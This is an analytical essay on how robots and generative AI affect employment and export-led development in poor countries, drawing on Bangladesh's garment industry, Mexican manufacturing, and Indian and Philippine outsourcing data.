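Bangladesh's garment exports rose from $12.5 billion in 2010 to about $40 billion in 2023, but the industry employed around 4 million people in both years (Razzaque, Islam and colleagues, *Beyond Jobless Growth*, 2026). The number of workers per $1 million of exports therefore fell from 320 to 100. In the early 1990s it was about 545, according to Razzaque's *Bangladesh's Growth Illusion*.

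Razzaque and colleagues attribute the flat employment mostly to automation and heavier use of machinery. Machines have played a part. FashionUnited's *How does automation affect workers in Bangladesh's RMG sector?* describes a 2024 study in which BRAC University in Dhaka surveyed 429 garment workers in three districts and interviewed 26 other people in the industry. Just Style reported that cutting rooms had 48% fewer workers per production line than before and sewing had 27% fewer. A survey that small can't give a reliable figure for 4 million workers, but a decline is believable. If sewing lines did shrink by 27% while total employment held steady, there must now be about 37% more lines, with extra orders creating roughly as many jobs as machines removed.

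Technology probably explains less than half of the rise in exports per worker. The Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies puts the garment industry's productivity growth at 4.19% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Bangladesh RMG workers part of trade unions get 10% higher wages*. At that rate, output per worker would have risen by about 70% from 2010 to 2023, but exports per worker more than tripled. Higher prices, a move into more expensive clothes and errors in the employment count could all have contributed to the rest.

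Machines did not destroy all of the missing jobs. At the 2010 ratio, $40 billion of exports would have needed 12.8 million workers, but Bangladesh would probably never have won that many orders with factories that needed so much labour. China and Vietnam need fewer than 50 workers per $1 million of garment exports. A supplier that needed 320 would have to pay less than a sixth of their wages to match their labour costs. Some of the machines that reduced the number of workers on each line may well have kept factories open.

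Women have lost the most. Bangladeshi manufacturing employed over 3.75 million women in 2013 but only 1.95 million in 2024. Women once held nearly 80% of garment jobs, but estimates of their share now vary widely: Razzaque and colleagues give 39% for 2022, while The Daily Star's *Women built the RMG might. Now they are losing ground* (2026) puts it just below 55%. Machines took over many of the repetitive tasks that women did, but Razzaque and colleagues think other changes mattered too. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, new compliance rules led factories to prefer experienced workers over new recruits. Foreign buyers also concentrated their orders on fewer, larger suppliers, and the first generation of women in the industry is retiring without enough replacements.

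These changes began before current AI. Garment employment in Bangladesh was already growing more slowly than garment exports when the World Bank published *Creating Jobs and Diversifying Exports in Bangladesh* in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

### Where the job-loss forecasts come from

The two alarming figures that bring Bangladesh into many warnings about AI are not good evidence about what AI will do. One is a 60% loss of garment jobs by 2041, and the other is a loss of 1.22 million jobs at an unspecified date.

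The 60% comes from *Future Skills*, a study that the government programme a2i carried out with local and foreign experts between May and October 2018. It put the loss at 2.7 million garment jobs, according to The Daily Star's *53.8 lakh jobs will be at stake*. AI Frontiers repeated the 60% figure in December 2025 as the prediction of "some experts", without mentioning that it dated from 2018. *Is Bangladesh Ready for the Future of Work?* (Bhattacharya, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to women's garment jobs. Since 2.7 million is 60% of 4.5 million, which is roughly the whole garment workforce, the original estimate seems to have included men.

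The 1.22 million figure comes from *How would Automation Impact Employment in the Manufacturing Sector of Bangladesh?* (Uddin and Islam, 2024). They used two rounds of a manufacturing survey to estimate how much factories produce from a given amount of labour and capital, and treated the output that labour and capital did not explain as the effect of technology. They then estimated how employment would change if only technology improved. Of the 5.3 million manufacturing jobs, a 15% improvement would remove 688,000, a 30% improvement 1.22 million and a 50% improvement 1.8 million.

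Those answers are almost exactly 5.3 million divided by 1.15, 1.3 and 1.5. The job losses follow from the assumption that sales do not grow, so the factories make the same amount as before with fewer people. Uddin and Islam also calculate that if the industry grew by 10% a year, manufacturing employment would rise by 2.02 million by 2025. They add that the losses would not occur if the new technology helped workers instead of replacing them.

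Bhattacharya and colleagues report the 1.22 million as garment jobs, although the figure covers all manufacturing. Bangladesh Pratidin (2025) reported a similar warning, that 1 million garment jobs would be lost if the use of technology rose by 50%. That warning came from Farhin Islam, the co-author of the 1.22 million estimate, so it is not an independent second opinion.

Garment exports grew quickly enough in the 2010s to offset the labour saved, so fixed sales would have been a bad assumption for that decade. The assumption would be much more reasonable for an industry that had stopped growing.

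### What a sewing robot has to beat

Robots do best with rigid parts that arrive in the same position every time. Cloth stretches, folds and slips, and sewing machine operators constantly correct for this by sight and touch. Goldberg and Ruta report that robots could technically replace 64% of jobs in textiles, but the industry uses only 0.35 robots per million hours of labour, compared with 10.8 in car making. In Bangladesh, the BRAC University team found that three of ten production stages were fully automated. Wood (2025) reports in *Automation study suggests mixed impact for garment workers* that spinning, dyeing and fabric finishing had advanced furthest, while sewing, which employs the most people, was still semi-automated.

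Cost is the other obstacle. A worker who earns $3 a day for 300 days costs $900 a year. A factory that borrows at 15% and keeps a robot for ten years can therefore pay at most about $4,500 for each worker it replaces, including installation. Having specialists fit the robot into the production line and program it adds 40 to 150% to the purchase price, according to an estimate cited in *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020). The robot itself would have to cost at most $1,800 to $3,200 per worker replaced, and less once electricity and repairs are included.

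A robot that worked three shifts could replace three people, which raises the limit to about $13,500, including installation. Humanoid and other general-purpose robots matter here mainly because a machine that could learn a new seam by itself would need much less installation work. But even a very cheap one would not pay for itself in Dhaka until it could handle cloth about as fast as a person.

A factory near its customers can pay more for a robot than a factory abroad, because it also saves on freight and tariffs. A shirt might contain 30 cents of Bangladeshi labour and cost 50 cents in freight and tariffs. A robot in Dhaka saves money only if it sews the shirt for under 30 cents, but one in Ohio does so at anything under 80 cents. If the Ohio firm also borrows at 5% while the Dhaka firm borrows at 15%, it can pay about four times as much for the same robot.

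The German sportswear company Adidas tried something close to this with shoes. Its two "Speedfactories", in Ansbach and Atlanta, were designed to make 500,000 pairs a year using mostly robots and about 160 staff, while a typical factory in Asia employed more than 1,000. Many writers in the late 2010s treated them as the start of a trend. In 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

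Garment automation will probably start with simple clothes. Hoque, Rasiah and colleagues (2021), in *Linkages among automation, job displacement and reshoring*, expect machines to replace many of the people who make basic garments, while people continue to sew fashionable and complicated ones. That would especially hurt countries new to the industry, whose inexperienced workers usually start with basic garments.

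### What robots in rich countries did to poor exporters

Some industries have used robots for decades, so economists can measure the effect on poor countries directly. The most worrying results come from Mexico, whose exports to the United States were worth about 30% of its GDP in 2015.

Faber compared Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015 by how much American robots competed with their workers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose American carmakers install 100,000 robots, and American imports of Mexican cars and parts equal 5% of what those carmakers produce. Faber would count 5,000 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. If 200,000 Mexicans make cars and parts for export, there are 25 competing robots for every thousand of them. A city where a fifth of workers have such jobs would then have five competing robots per thousand workers.

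American firms might have bought robots because their Mexican suppliers were already doing badly, so Faber predicted American robot use from robot use in other countries, which Mexican problems were unlikely to affect. Employment relative to population grew 0.43 percentage points less in an area with average exposure than in an area with none. Across Mexico that comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs. Men and less educated machine operators lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting plants fell by similar proportions, as one would expect if American robots were replacing Mexican production.

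The national total is less certain than the differences between areas because it assumes that American robots had no effect on the unexposed areas, which may have lost customers or gained workers. Faber also points out that the missing jobs include those from production that never moved to Mexico, as well as production that returned to the United States.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, 2019) studied Mexican municipalities from 2004 to 2014 and found a milder effect. One extra American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase over that decade, lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. Manufacturing jobs fell in places that specialised in tasks robots could do, but overall employment did not.

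A broader study of trade between rich and poor countries seems to contradict both. Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, followed robots and trade by country and industry over about two decades. They also had to rule out the possibility that trade was driving robot use, so they predicted robot use from each country's labour costs, the share of replaceable tasks in each industry and the worldwide stock of robots. When a rich country's industry used 10% more robots for a given amount of labour, its imports from less developed countries rose by 6.1% and its exports to them by 11.8%. An industry that bought $100 million of goods from poor countries and sold them $100 million would, with 10% more robots, buy $106.1 million and sell $111.8 million. Poor countries would sell more, but their trade balance in that industry would be $5.7 million worse.

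Both sets of results can be true because they concern different kinds of trade. A factory that automates can cut its prices, sell more and therefore need more parts, and most of the extra imports that Bastos and colleagues found were parts and components. A wiring maker in Thailand could therefore gain from German robots. Mexico, however, spent decades importing American components, assembling them and sending the finished goods back. Robots are good at assembly, so American robots could replace workers in Ciudad Juárez. Faber also notes that in a 2018 version of the trade study, the increase in imports from poorer countries disappeared when the analysis covered only the United States.

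Bangladesh sells finished clothes, so it resembles Mexico more than it resembles the parts maker. But the Mexican losses came from robots in industries such as cars and electronics. Textiles, clothing and leather used fewer robots than any other manufacturing industry between 2004 and 2015, according to Brookings' *Have robots grounded the flying geese?*. All these studies also cover a period before current AI, when machines mostly repeated programmed movements. Even AI Frontiers, while arguing that AI threatens poor countries' development, admitted in late 2025 that it was too early for concrete evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

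### Did production come home?

Reshoring, in which a company brings production back to its home country, is the most direct sign that machines at home are replacing workers abroad. Research is divided on whether automation causes it. The World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019) gives the pessimistic view, in which poor countries lose the work and low-skilled workers in rich countries don't get it. Faber notes that European firms surveyed about their reshoring decisions also named automation as one of their three main reasons.

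*Does Automation Adoption Drive Reshoring?*, a cross-country study of 2008 to 2019, found that countries that automated more had less reshoring. Its measure of reshoring covers imports of both finished goods and components. The link was strongest from 2008 to 2013, when 1% more automation went with about 0.28% less reshoring. One explanation, which Baur, Flach and Gourevich (2022) also describe, is that automated firms grow and buy more from abroad. The pattern might change if robots became able to do the whole job, because firms would then have less to import.

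Much of the production that left China in recent years went to other countries with lower wages. Goldberg and Ruta report that China's share of American imports fell by 8 percentage points between 2017 and 2023, while Vietnam and Mexico sold more to the United States. American tariffs were the main reason. Ossa and Redding (2026), in *The Economics of Tariffs*, describe the result as a large-scale shift of supply chains from China to third countries, and Milberg and Johnston (2026) see possible opportunities in this for other developing countries. Goldberg and Ruta are less hopeful, because the tariffs that the United States introduced in 2025 may be closing this opportunity and because Vietnam and Mexico often got their extra orders by assembling more Chinese components.

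Tariffs are only one of the rival explanations for poor countries' difficulties. Goldberg and Ruta, who blame politics more than technology, also point to Chinese subsidies, which have raised China's exports to developing countries more than its exports to rich ones. The subsidies can undercut a poor country's factories at home and compete with them abroad. The European Union's carbon tariff will hit some African exporters especially hard, such as Mozambique and Zimbabwe. The World Trade Organization has become too weak to protect small countries from discrimination by large ones.

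The causes can also reinforce each other. A company that fears the next tariff may bring production home and buy robots to make it affordable there. WITA's *Will trade uncertainty boost automation?* examines this possibility. In such cases, counting robots and lost exports is not enough to show which cause came first, though each should leave a different pattern.

| Main cause | Where the orders go | Jobs in the poor country |
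|---|---|---|
| Machines in rich countries | To factories near the customer, at the expense of most poor exporters | Fall with orders |
| Machines in the exporter's own factories | They stay, and may grow | Fall for each item made, even while exports rise |
| Tariffs | To suppliers that face lower tariffs | Fall with orders, and may recover if tariffs change |
| China's scale and subsidies | To Chinese factories | Fall with orders |
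| Weak demand | Nowhere, since suppliers everywhere sell less | Fall with orders and recover with demand |

Bangladesh in the 2010s fits the second row well, but its trouble in 2026 looks different. Garment export earnings fell by 3.41% in the 2025–26 financial year and average prices by 1.55%, according to the manufacturers' association, and about 400 factories have closed in three years (Just Style, *BGMEA calls for state backing as Bangladesh garment export growth slows*). Employers laid off at least 20,000 workers in the first half of 2026, most of them in garments (Singsit 2026, *Data shows 20,000 Bangladesh RMG workers laid off in first half 2026*). One manufacturer dismissed 3,000 people in July.

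Oman Observer's *Factories shed workers in Bangladesh garment sector* (2026) attributes the layoffs to slowing exports, weak demand and competition from India and Vietnam. The Economist's *Bangladesh's main industry is battered by blackouts and rising costs* (2026) adds local causes. India and Vietnam rely largely on human workers, so these reports give little sign that robots in rich countries are taking the work. Bangladesh is also about to lose trade preferences when it leaves the United Nations' list of least developed countries, which would raise the price of its clothes in some markets regardless of automation.

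Automation in Bangladeshi factories hurts workers far more in a slump, however. The fall in earnings and prices implies that the industry sold about 1.9% fewer clothes. If productivity kept rising by 4.19% a year while sales fell by 1.9% a year, factories would need nearly 6% fewer workers each year, or about 230,000 fewer in the first year. This is close to what Uddin and Islam assumed, and it would not require any new sewing robots.

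Dong worries about factories that companies never build. If a machine in Guangdong gets close enough in cost to a worker in Dhaka, buyers may stop opening factories in the next poor country in line, and job-loss statistics would not show the harm. The FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* argues that robots and AI are already closing off this route to growth, though it describes its argument as a sketch that still needs testing. It reports that manufacturing provides 22% of jobs in Vietnam but only 7.4% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Most African countries therefore have few factory jobs to lose, but they could miss out on a great deal of growth.

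Amirapu and Subramanian (2025) still think that labour-intensive exports may be the best route to shared prosperity for the poorest regions, if middle-income countries leave those markets. The best test is where new clothing and shoe factories open as wages rise in China and Vietnam. If buyers choose automated plants in China or near their customers over cheap, well-run sites in Africa, the evidence that automation is closing this route will be much stronger. People have still done nearly all the sewing during the shift away from China so far, but according to Goldberg and Ruta, the countries that gained already had strong links to global supply chains, and low-income countries mostly did not benefit.

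## What AI has done to office and call-centre exports

Countries that struggle to win factory orders can sell office work instead. Once phone calls and internet connections became cheap, an accountant in Manila or a programmer in Bangalore could work for a company in Ohio without anyone paying freight or tariffs. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* describes how rich countries came to specialise in solving complex problems, and emerging economies in routine knowledge tasks such as answering customers' calls.

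Office and call-centre exports seemed to offer poor countries a way to skip the factory stage. They earned dollars and taught skills, as Korea's factories had, and they needed no port. But they were much worse than factories at employing the poor, because foreign clients want people who have finished school and usually speak good English. India's technology industry contributes nearly 7% of GDP, according to *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), a report by the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, but it employs only about 1% of the country's workers.

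### Why work that travels well is easy to automate

A job is easy to send abroad if people can do it entirely on a screen or by phone, and if the company can specify exactly what it wants and check the result from a distance. Under Development, a newsletter about poor countries' economies, points out that the same features make a job easy to automate. Work that arrives as text or speech is already in a form that a language model can handle. The script that a bank writes for new agents in Manila can also serve as instructions for a model. The bank can judge the model by the same measures it uses for its agents, such as how many callers ring back, and can train it on recorded calls.

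Sewing is also easy to specify and check, but it needs hands, which gives it a protection from automation that office work lacks. Betai and Chen (2026) add in *Automation without Borders* that a robot works in one place, while generative AI, which produces text, code or images, can do digital tasks anywhere. A client can therefore stop buying from India without building anything at home.

Investors saw early that AI could threaten call centres. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The world's largest call-centre company then lost over a quarter of its market value in one morning.

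### Revenue and jobs in India and the Philippines

Neither country's industry has shrunk so far. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, estimates in *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that the industry's revenue was $315 billion in the financial year that ended in March 2026 (FY2026), up 6.1% from the year before. Exports brought in $246 billion of that. Outlook Business reports that employment rose from 5.82 million to 5.95 million. If jobs had grown as fast as revenue, the industry would have added about 355,000 instead of roughly 135,000, though higher prices and a move into better-paid work explain part of the gap.

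The Philippines depends more heavily on routine work. Of the 1.89 million people in its outsourcing industry in 2025, 1.68 million worked in contact centres and business-process services such as accounting. The table uses the trade body's own figures, from IBPAP's *Industry Overview* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Year | Revenue | Workers | Net new jobs | Revenue per worker |
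|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $26.3 billion | 1.30 million | 70,000 | $20,200 |
| 2022 | $32.5 billion | 1.57 million | 120,000 | $20,700 |
| 2023 | $35.5 billion | 1.70 million | 130,000 | $20,900 |
| 2024 | $38.0 billion | 1.82 million | 120,000 | $20,900 |
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | 70,000 | $21,300 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $42.3 billion | 1.94 million | 50,000 | $21,800 |

Under Development gives 135,000 new jobs for 2023, 120,000 for 2024 and 80,000 for 2025. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, also put the 2025 figure at 80,000, according to BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*. Rounding in the headcounts can explain the differences. On either set of numbers, the industry created far fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2024.

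In July 2026 IBPAP cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). The lower figure is below the 2025 workforce. IBPAP blamed AI, changes in what buyers want, and competition from newer centres such as Egypt, South Africa and Colombia. Its low scenario also allows for bad policy in the Philippines.

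The old target and both new ones imply revenue of about $23,500 per worker, so IBPAP cut its jobs target because it expects foreign clients to spend less than it had hoped, not because it expects AI to help each Filipino do more. Madrid said that AI was not yet really used at scale in the industry, and that companies had found other work for the entry-level staff affected by it.

### The end of a hiring boom

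Total employment changes slowly, so falling demand for workers shows up first in hiring. India's top IT firms hired about 600,000 new graduates in FY2022 and about 120,000 in FY2025, according to Under Development. Nasscom's annual figures cover net job growth, not graduate hiring, so they can't confirm the size of the drop. But Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed in February 2026 that campus hiring had come down, Business Standard reports. Net hiring held steady, at 133,000 in FY2025 and 135,000 in FY2026.

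Graduate hiring can fall sharply even when a firm's workforce grows as fast as before, because firms also hire to replace people who leave. A hypothetical firm of 100,000 people that wants to grow by 2,000 in a year must hire 27,000 if 25% of its staff leave, but only 15,000 if 13% leave. When a boom ends and fewer people change jobs, firms need far fewer graduates even if software has replaced no one.

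The timing also points to the pandemic boom. The 600,000 peak came in FY2022, when companies everywhere were rushing to move their business online, and that year ended eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *IT Services* (2026), by the Indian rating agency ICRA, dates the slowdown in demand to before AI became a serious disruption. The United States and Europe provide 80 to 90% of Indian IT firms' revenue, and growth in both has weakened. ICRA expects hiring to stay low until demand improves.

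Weak demand alone would not explain why revenue is growing at 6% a year and employment at 2%. Firms that hired too many people in the boom can grow for a while by giving idle staff more to do, but that can't last, and FY2026 was already the fourth year after the peak. If hiring stays flat once the spare staff are busy, AI will be the more likely cause.

Hiring in the Philippines slowed later, which makes AI a more plausible cause. But the industry added 70,000 jobs in 2025, about as many as in each of 2018 and 2019. Its workforce grew by 3.8% in 2025, compared with more than 5% in each of those earlier years. A return to normal hiring probably explains much of the slowdown, and competition and AI some of the rest. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that geopolitical uncertainty has also made foreign buyers slower to decide on new investments.

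The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* uses job advertisements from 196,202 South Asian firms to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't, which should separate AI's effect from a general slump. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements fell by 1.6% for an increase in AI exposure from the bottom quarter to the top quarter. For the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace, monthly listings fell by about 20%. This is the best evidence that AI has reduced hiring in the region, but it may overstate the effect. The pandemic boom was largest in software and other digital work, so its end would have hit the same occupations hardest.

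### Freelancers and trade statistics

Freelance platforms react fastest to new technology because clients hire for one small task at a time, without long contracts. On one leading platform, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites these results from Demirci and colleagues.

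Pay fell too, with posted hourly rates for translation on the platform Upwork dropping by more than 20% after ChatGPT's launch, according to Under Development. A translator who lost a fifth of her jobs and a fifth of her hourly rate would earn 36% less. Freelancers in poor countries are badly placed to resist because they far outnumber the available jobs. Kenyan freelancers have usually won foreign work by charging less, and *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) warns that AI could erode that advantage.

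Platforms are a small part of the trade, however, and these figures cover freelancers everywhere, including in rich countries. *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services* (2026), by Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar, covers the trade as a whole, using American evidence. The World Bank's 2026 report, for which it was a background paper, cites it for finding no measurable effect of AI on the offshoring of services. The report also cites Betai and Chen for finding that AI displaced outsourced work on online platforms.

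Both findings can be right, because a bank with a multi-year contract with an Indian supplier can't drop it as quickly as a small business can stop hiring a translator. The result for the United States is still reassuring about the present. North America buys 65 to 70% of the Philippines' outsourcing services, so if American companies had already replaced a large part of that work, the trade figures should show it. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen to contracts that come up for renewal in 2027.

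### When AI helped the agents

Early evidence suggested that AI would help call-centre workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The agents' productivity rose by 15% on average. The newest workers gained 34% and the most skilled hardly anything, according to Under Development. RIETI's *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization* takes the optimistic view that generative AI assists workers instead of replacing them, and could open foreign markets by removing language barriers.

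But the study measured how much each agent did, not how many agents a company needs. If agents become 15% more productive and the number of calls stays the same, a company needs 13% fewer agents. Across the 1.68 million Filipinos in contact centres and business-process work, that would be about 220,000 jobs. Only growth in sales can prevent the loss, and so far it has. The industry's revenue rose by 24% between 2022 and 2025.

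According to research reviewed by the Asian think tank LIRNEasia (2026), AI could help with or take over about 50% of a customer-service agent's tasks in late 2022 and about 80% two years later. Early AI assistants only suggested replies to a human agent, but voice agents can now hold a conversation themselves.

Later studies find the losses concentrated among beginners. The World Bank cites several from rich countries in which AI reduced employment among entry-level graduates, software developers and clerical workers. A study of job advertisements in China from 2018 to 2024 found the largest effects on entry-level, high-wage and highly educated positions. Beginners had also gained the most from the assistant. Both results may have the same cause, because software that can pass on an experienced agent's know-how to a newcomer can also use it to do the newcomer's work.

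### What the 4.5% estimate counts

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. It could also make workers more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the poorer countries and 18.7% in the richer ones. The Bank treats the difference as an opportunity and urges governments to adopt AI quickly.

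Researchers make such estimates by scoring tasks. The measure the report relies on scores 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations on whether generative AI could technically automate them. An occupation that scores high on nearly all its tasks is a candidate for automation, while one with mixed scores is more likely to gain. The researchers then count how many people in each country work in each occupation. Poor countries have few jobs at risk by this measure, mainly because they have many farmers and few clerks.

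AI exposure scores can be too high for some workers in poor countries. In *Disruption without Dividend*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) found from skills surveys that people in highly exposed occupations in developing countries do far fewer of the analytical tasks that AI is good at than their counterparts in rich countries. They want exposure measures to reflect this. The correction makes sense for a town-hall clerk in Malawi, but it would be wrong for a clerk in Manila who processes American insurance claims, because she does the same tasks as a clerk in the United States.

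The 4.5% includes the Manila clerk, since the scoring covers her occupation wherever her customers live, but it doesn't show how soon she might lose her job. The World Bank explains the smaller job losses in poor countries partly by their slow adoption of AI. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones. For exported work, however, the relevant adoption rate is the customer's.

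Suppose a lower-middle-income country has 200,000 clerks, half of whom work for American companies, and employers replace clerks in proportion to ChatGPT use. If the local rate of use applied to all of them, 9,400 would lose their jobs. If the American rate applied to those working for American companies, 29,700 would, about three times as many. ChatGPT use is a crude proxy for automation, but applying the local rate to everyone clearly underestimates the losses.

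Hiring data from South Asia are consistent with this. The slowdown after ChatGPT's release was sharpest at the local offices of foreign multinationals and milder at domestic firms without foreign customers, although those firms had also adopted less AI. Nasscom still counts the multinationals' offices in India among the industry's fastest-growing segments. These offices could be growing overall while advertising fewer of the jobs that AI can do.

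This doesn't show up in country-wide averages. In a study of 84 economies, job postings for easily replaced roles fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT, with no statistically significant fall elsewhere. Export office jobs are too small a share of most poor countries' employment to move such an average. Kruse and Yu's *The AI Exposure of Export-Linked Jobs*, another background paper for the World Bank, does look at exporters, and finds that export jobs are more exposed in rich countries than in poor ones. That describes Ethiopia and Vietnam reasonably well, since they mostly sell crops and manufactured goods, but not the Philippines.

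Job counts also leave out how valuable the jobs are. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as service exporters, in a region where some countries have youth unemployment above 25%. A country that lost only 2% of its jobs to AI could still lose most of the work its graduates hoped to get.

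The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, warns that developing countries may feel disruption from AI before its benefits, partly because of gaps in digital access (ILO announcement of the study by Gmyrek and colleagues).

### Can a cheap worker with AI beat AI alone?

Low wages keep out some technology. The World Bank notes that shops in poor countries rarely install cashierless checkouts because the sensors and maintenance cost more than cashiers do. But a chatbot needs no equipment in the shop and costs little to run, which weakens the usual counterargument that companies will choose a cheap worker who uses AI over AI by itself.

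The table below tests the reply with a simple example. By IBPAP's figures, revenue is about $20,100 a year per contact-centre and business-process worker, so an agent costs the client roughly $20,000. The other numbers are invented. The agent answers 10,000 queries a year, an AI assistant raises that by 15%, and AI costs 10 cents a query whether it assists or works alone. Queries that AI can't settle alone go to an agent with an AI assistant.

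| Who answers | Cost per query |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | $2.00 |
| Agent with AI assistant | $1.84 |
| AI first, settling one query in three | $1.33 |
| AI first, settling two in three | $0.71 |
| AI first, settling nine in ten | $0.28 |

A call-centre agent with an AI assistant is more competitive than one without, but less competitive than a system that resolves even a third of queries on its own. If AI resolved two-thirds of queries, as at Klarna, the number of queries would have to more than triple to keep the same agents busy.

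*Under Development* replies that wages stay the same while the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 50 each year. But in the example, if AI settles two queries in three, cutting its cost from 10 cents to 1 cent lowers the average cost per query only from 71 cents to about 59. Raising the share it settles to nine in ten, with AI still at 10 cents, lowers the average to 28 cents. The agents' jobs therefore depend mainly on how reliable AI becomes, since even a large fall in its price makes little difference once it is already far cheaper than a person.

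People keep their jobs where mistakes are expensive. At $1.84 a query, an agent who checks the AI's answers is worth paying if she prevents a $20 mistake in at least about 9% of queries, or a $500 mistake in about 0.4%. That might justify checking insurance claims, but not every password reset. Rules that require a person to approve certain decisions also protect some jobs, for as long as those rules last.

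AI may help office workers in poorer countries compete with workers in rich ones. If it helps the least experienced most, a Filipino bookkeeper with an AI assistant may do work that used to need an American accountant, for much less money. Better machine translation could give people who don't speak English the same opportunity, and the World Bank cites studies that describe this as a path to development led by services. India's exporters are already moving towards engineering, data analysis and running whole departments for foreign companies.

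That would bring in revenue but probably not create many jobs for beginners, because clients will want experienced people for the hard queries that AI can't settle. Korean factories could hire people with no skills and train them on the job, but an outsourcing industry that keeps only the difficult work would have far fewer jobs for them.

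## How late AI reaches poor economies, and what the delay costs

A call-centre worker in Manila can lose her job as soon as a bank in Ohio adopts AI, but the Philippines gains from AI only as fast as its own firms, farms and government offices learn to use it. A poor country could therefore have years of losses before it sees much benefit. How much this delay matters depends on how long it lasts and whether the country can catch up afterwards.

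How late AI reaches poor economies depends on what counts as reaching them. People use the word diffusion, the spread of a technology, for at least four things: having access to a chatbot, using one often, using AI to make goods or provide services, and automating a large share of what an economy produces. Poor countries are only months behind in access to chatbots but may be a decade or more behind in automation.

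### What the adoption figures count

The most encouraging figures are on access. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reports in *The Next Great Divergence* that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But those countries have more than 80% of the world's people, which implies that roughly one person in eight there uses AI, compared with about one in four elsewhere.

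The World Bank's 2026 report has a figure that bears on each of the four meanings, though some are only stand-ins.

| Meaning of diffusion | Richer countries | Poorer countries | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to open a chatbot | 1 month | 6 months | Average time from ChatGPT's launch until 3% of the population used it |
| Using one often | 25% | 0.7% | Internet users who used ChatGPT at all, high-income and low-income countries, April 2025 |
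| Using AI in production | 34% | 20% | Firms that had recently used a chatbot in their work, United States and six developing countries, 2026 |
| Automating production | 24% | 10% | Firms in the same survey that used AI agents or automated any process with AI |

The five-month gap in access is real, but 3% is a low threshold. The count is also based on devices and internet addresses, so one person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice.

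The table does not show how often people use AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month counts the same as someone who works with it all day. By this measure, an internet user in a rich country was 36 times as likely to use it as one in a low-income country. The 5.8% rate for upper-middle-income countries is too low because the data badly undercount China. Counting people who are offline as well would widen the gap with the poorest countries. UNDP estimates that two-thirds of people use AI in some rich countries, compared with close to 5% in many low-income ones.

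Computer activity records come closer to measuring how intensively people use AI. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) cites an International Monetary Fund analysis of Windows devices, which found that people in poorer countries use language models substantially less. But Windows records leave out phones, which are the only way many people in poor countries can get online.

The World Bank surveyed about 4,200 businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. Fewer than 5% of the Kenyan and Nigerian firms used AI in 2022, but about 40% did by 2025, the same as in the United States. However, the survey covers only registered firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. The survey also counts light use,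 so its adopters include 21% of the Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, most of which use a chatbot on a phone.

The last row of the table is the closest thing to a measure of automation, but it is a loose one, because it counts any firm that uses an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, for any task. Nobody has a good cross-country figure for the share of production that AI has automated. In the survey, the gap widens with firm size. Among firms with 20 or more workers, 42% in the United States used agents or automated processes, compared with 14% in the developing countries. Among smaller firms the figures were 14% and 8%. Larger firms do most of a country's exporting, so the gap is widest among the kind of firms the Korean route depended on.

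### Technologies arrive sooner but people use them less

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found the same pattern in older technologies in their 2018 paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, which covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. For each technology, they fitted a curve of its use over time. A country that gets a technology late has a similar curve that starts further to the right, and the horizontal distance is the adoption lag. The curve may also be lower because people and firms there use the technology less even after it arrives, and the vertical distance measures intensity of use.

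Latham-Proença ranks countries by how early they adopted a technology and compares the country a tenth of the way down the ranking with the one nine-tenths of the way down. The internet reached the earlier adopter three years after its invention and the later one after nine. The gap was also six years for personal computers, and it was eight for mobile phones. These gaps in arrival shrank over two centuries.

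The gaps in use grew. Once a technology had arrived, non-Western countries on average used it at 47% of the Western level, and heavy users used it about eight times as intensively as light ones. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-19th century to this difference in use, which would mean that a country can have every modern technology and still fall further behind.

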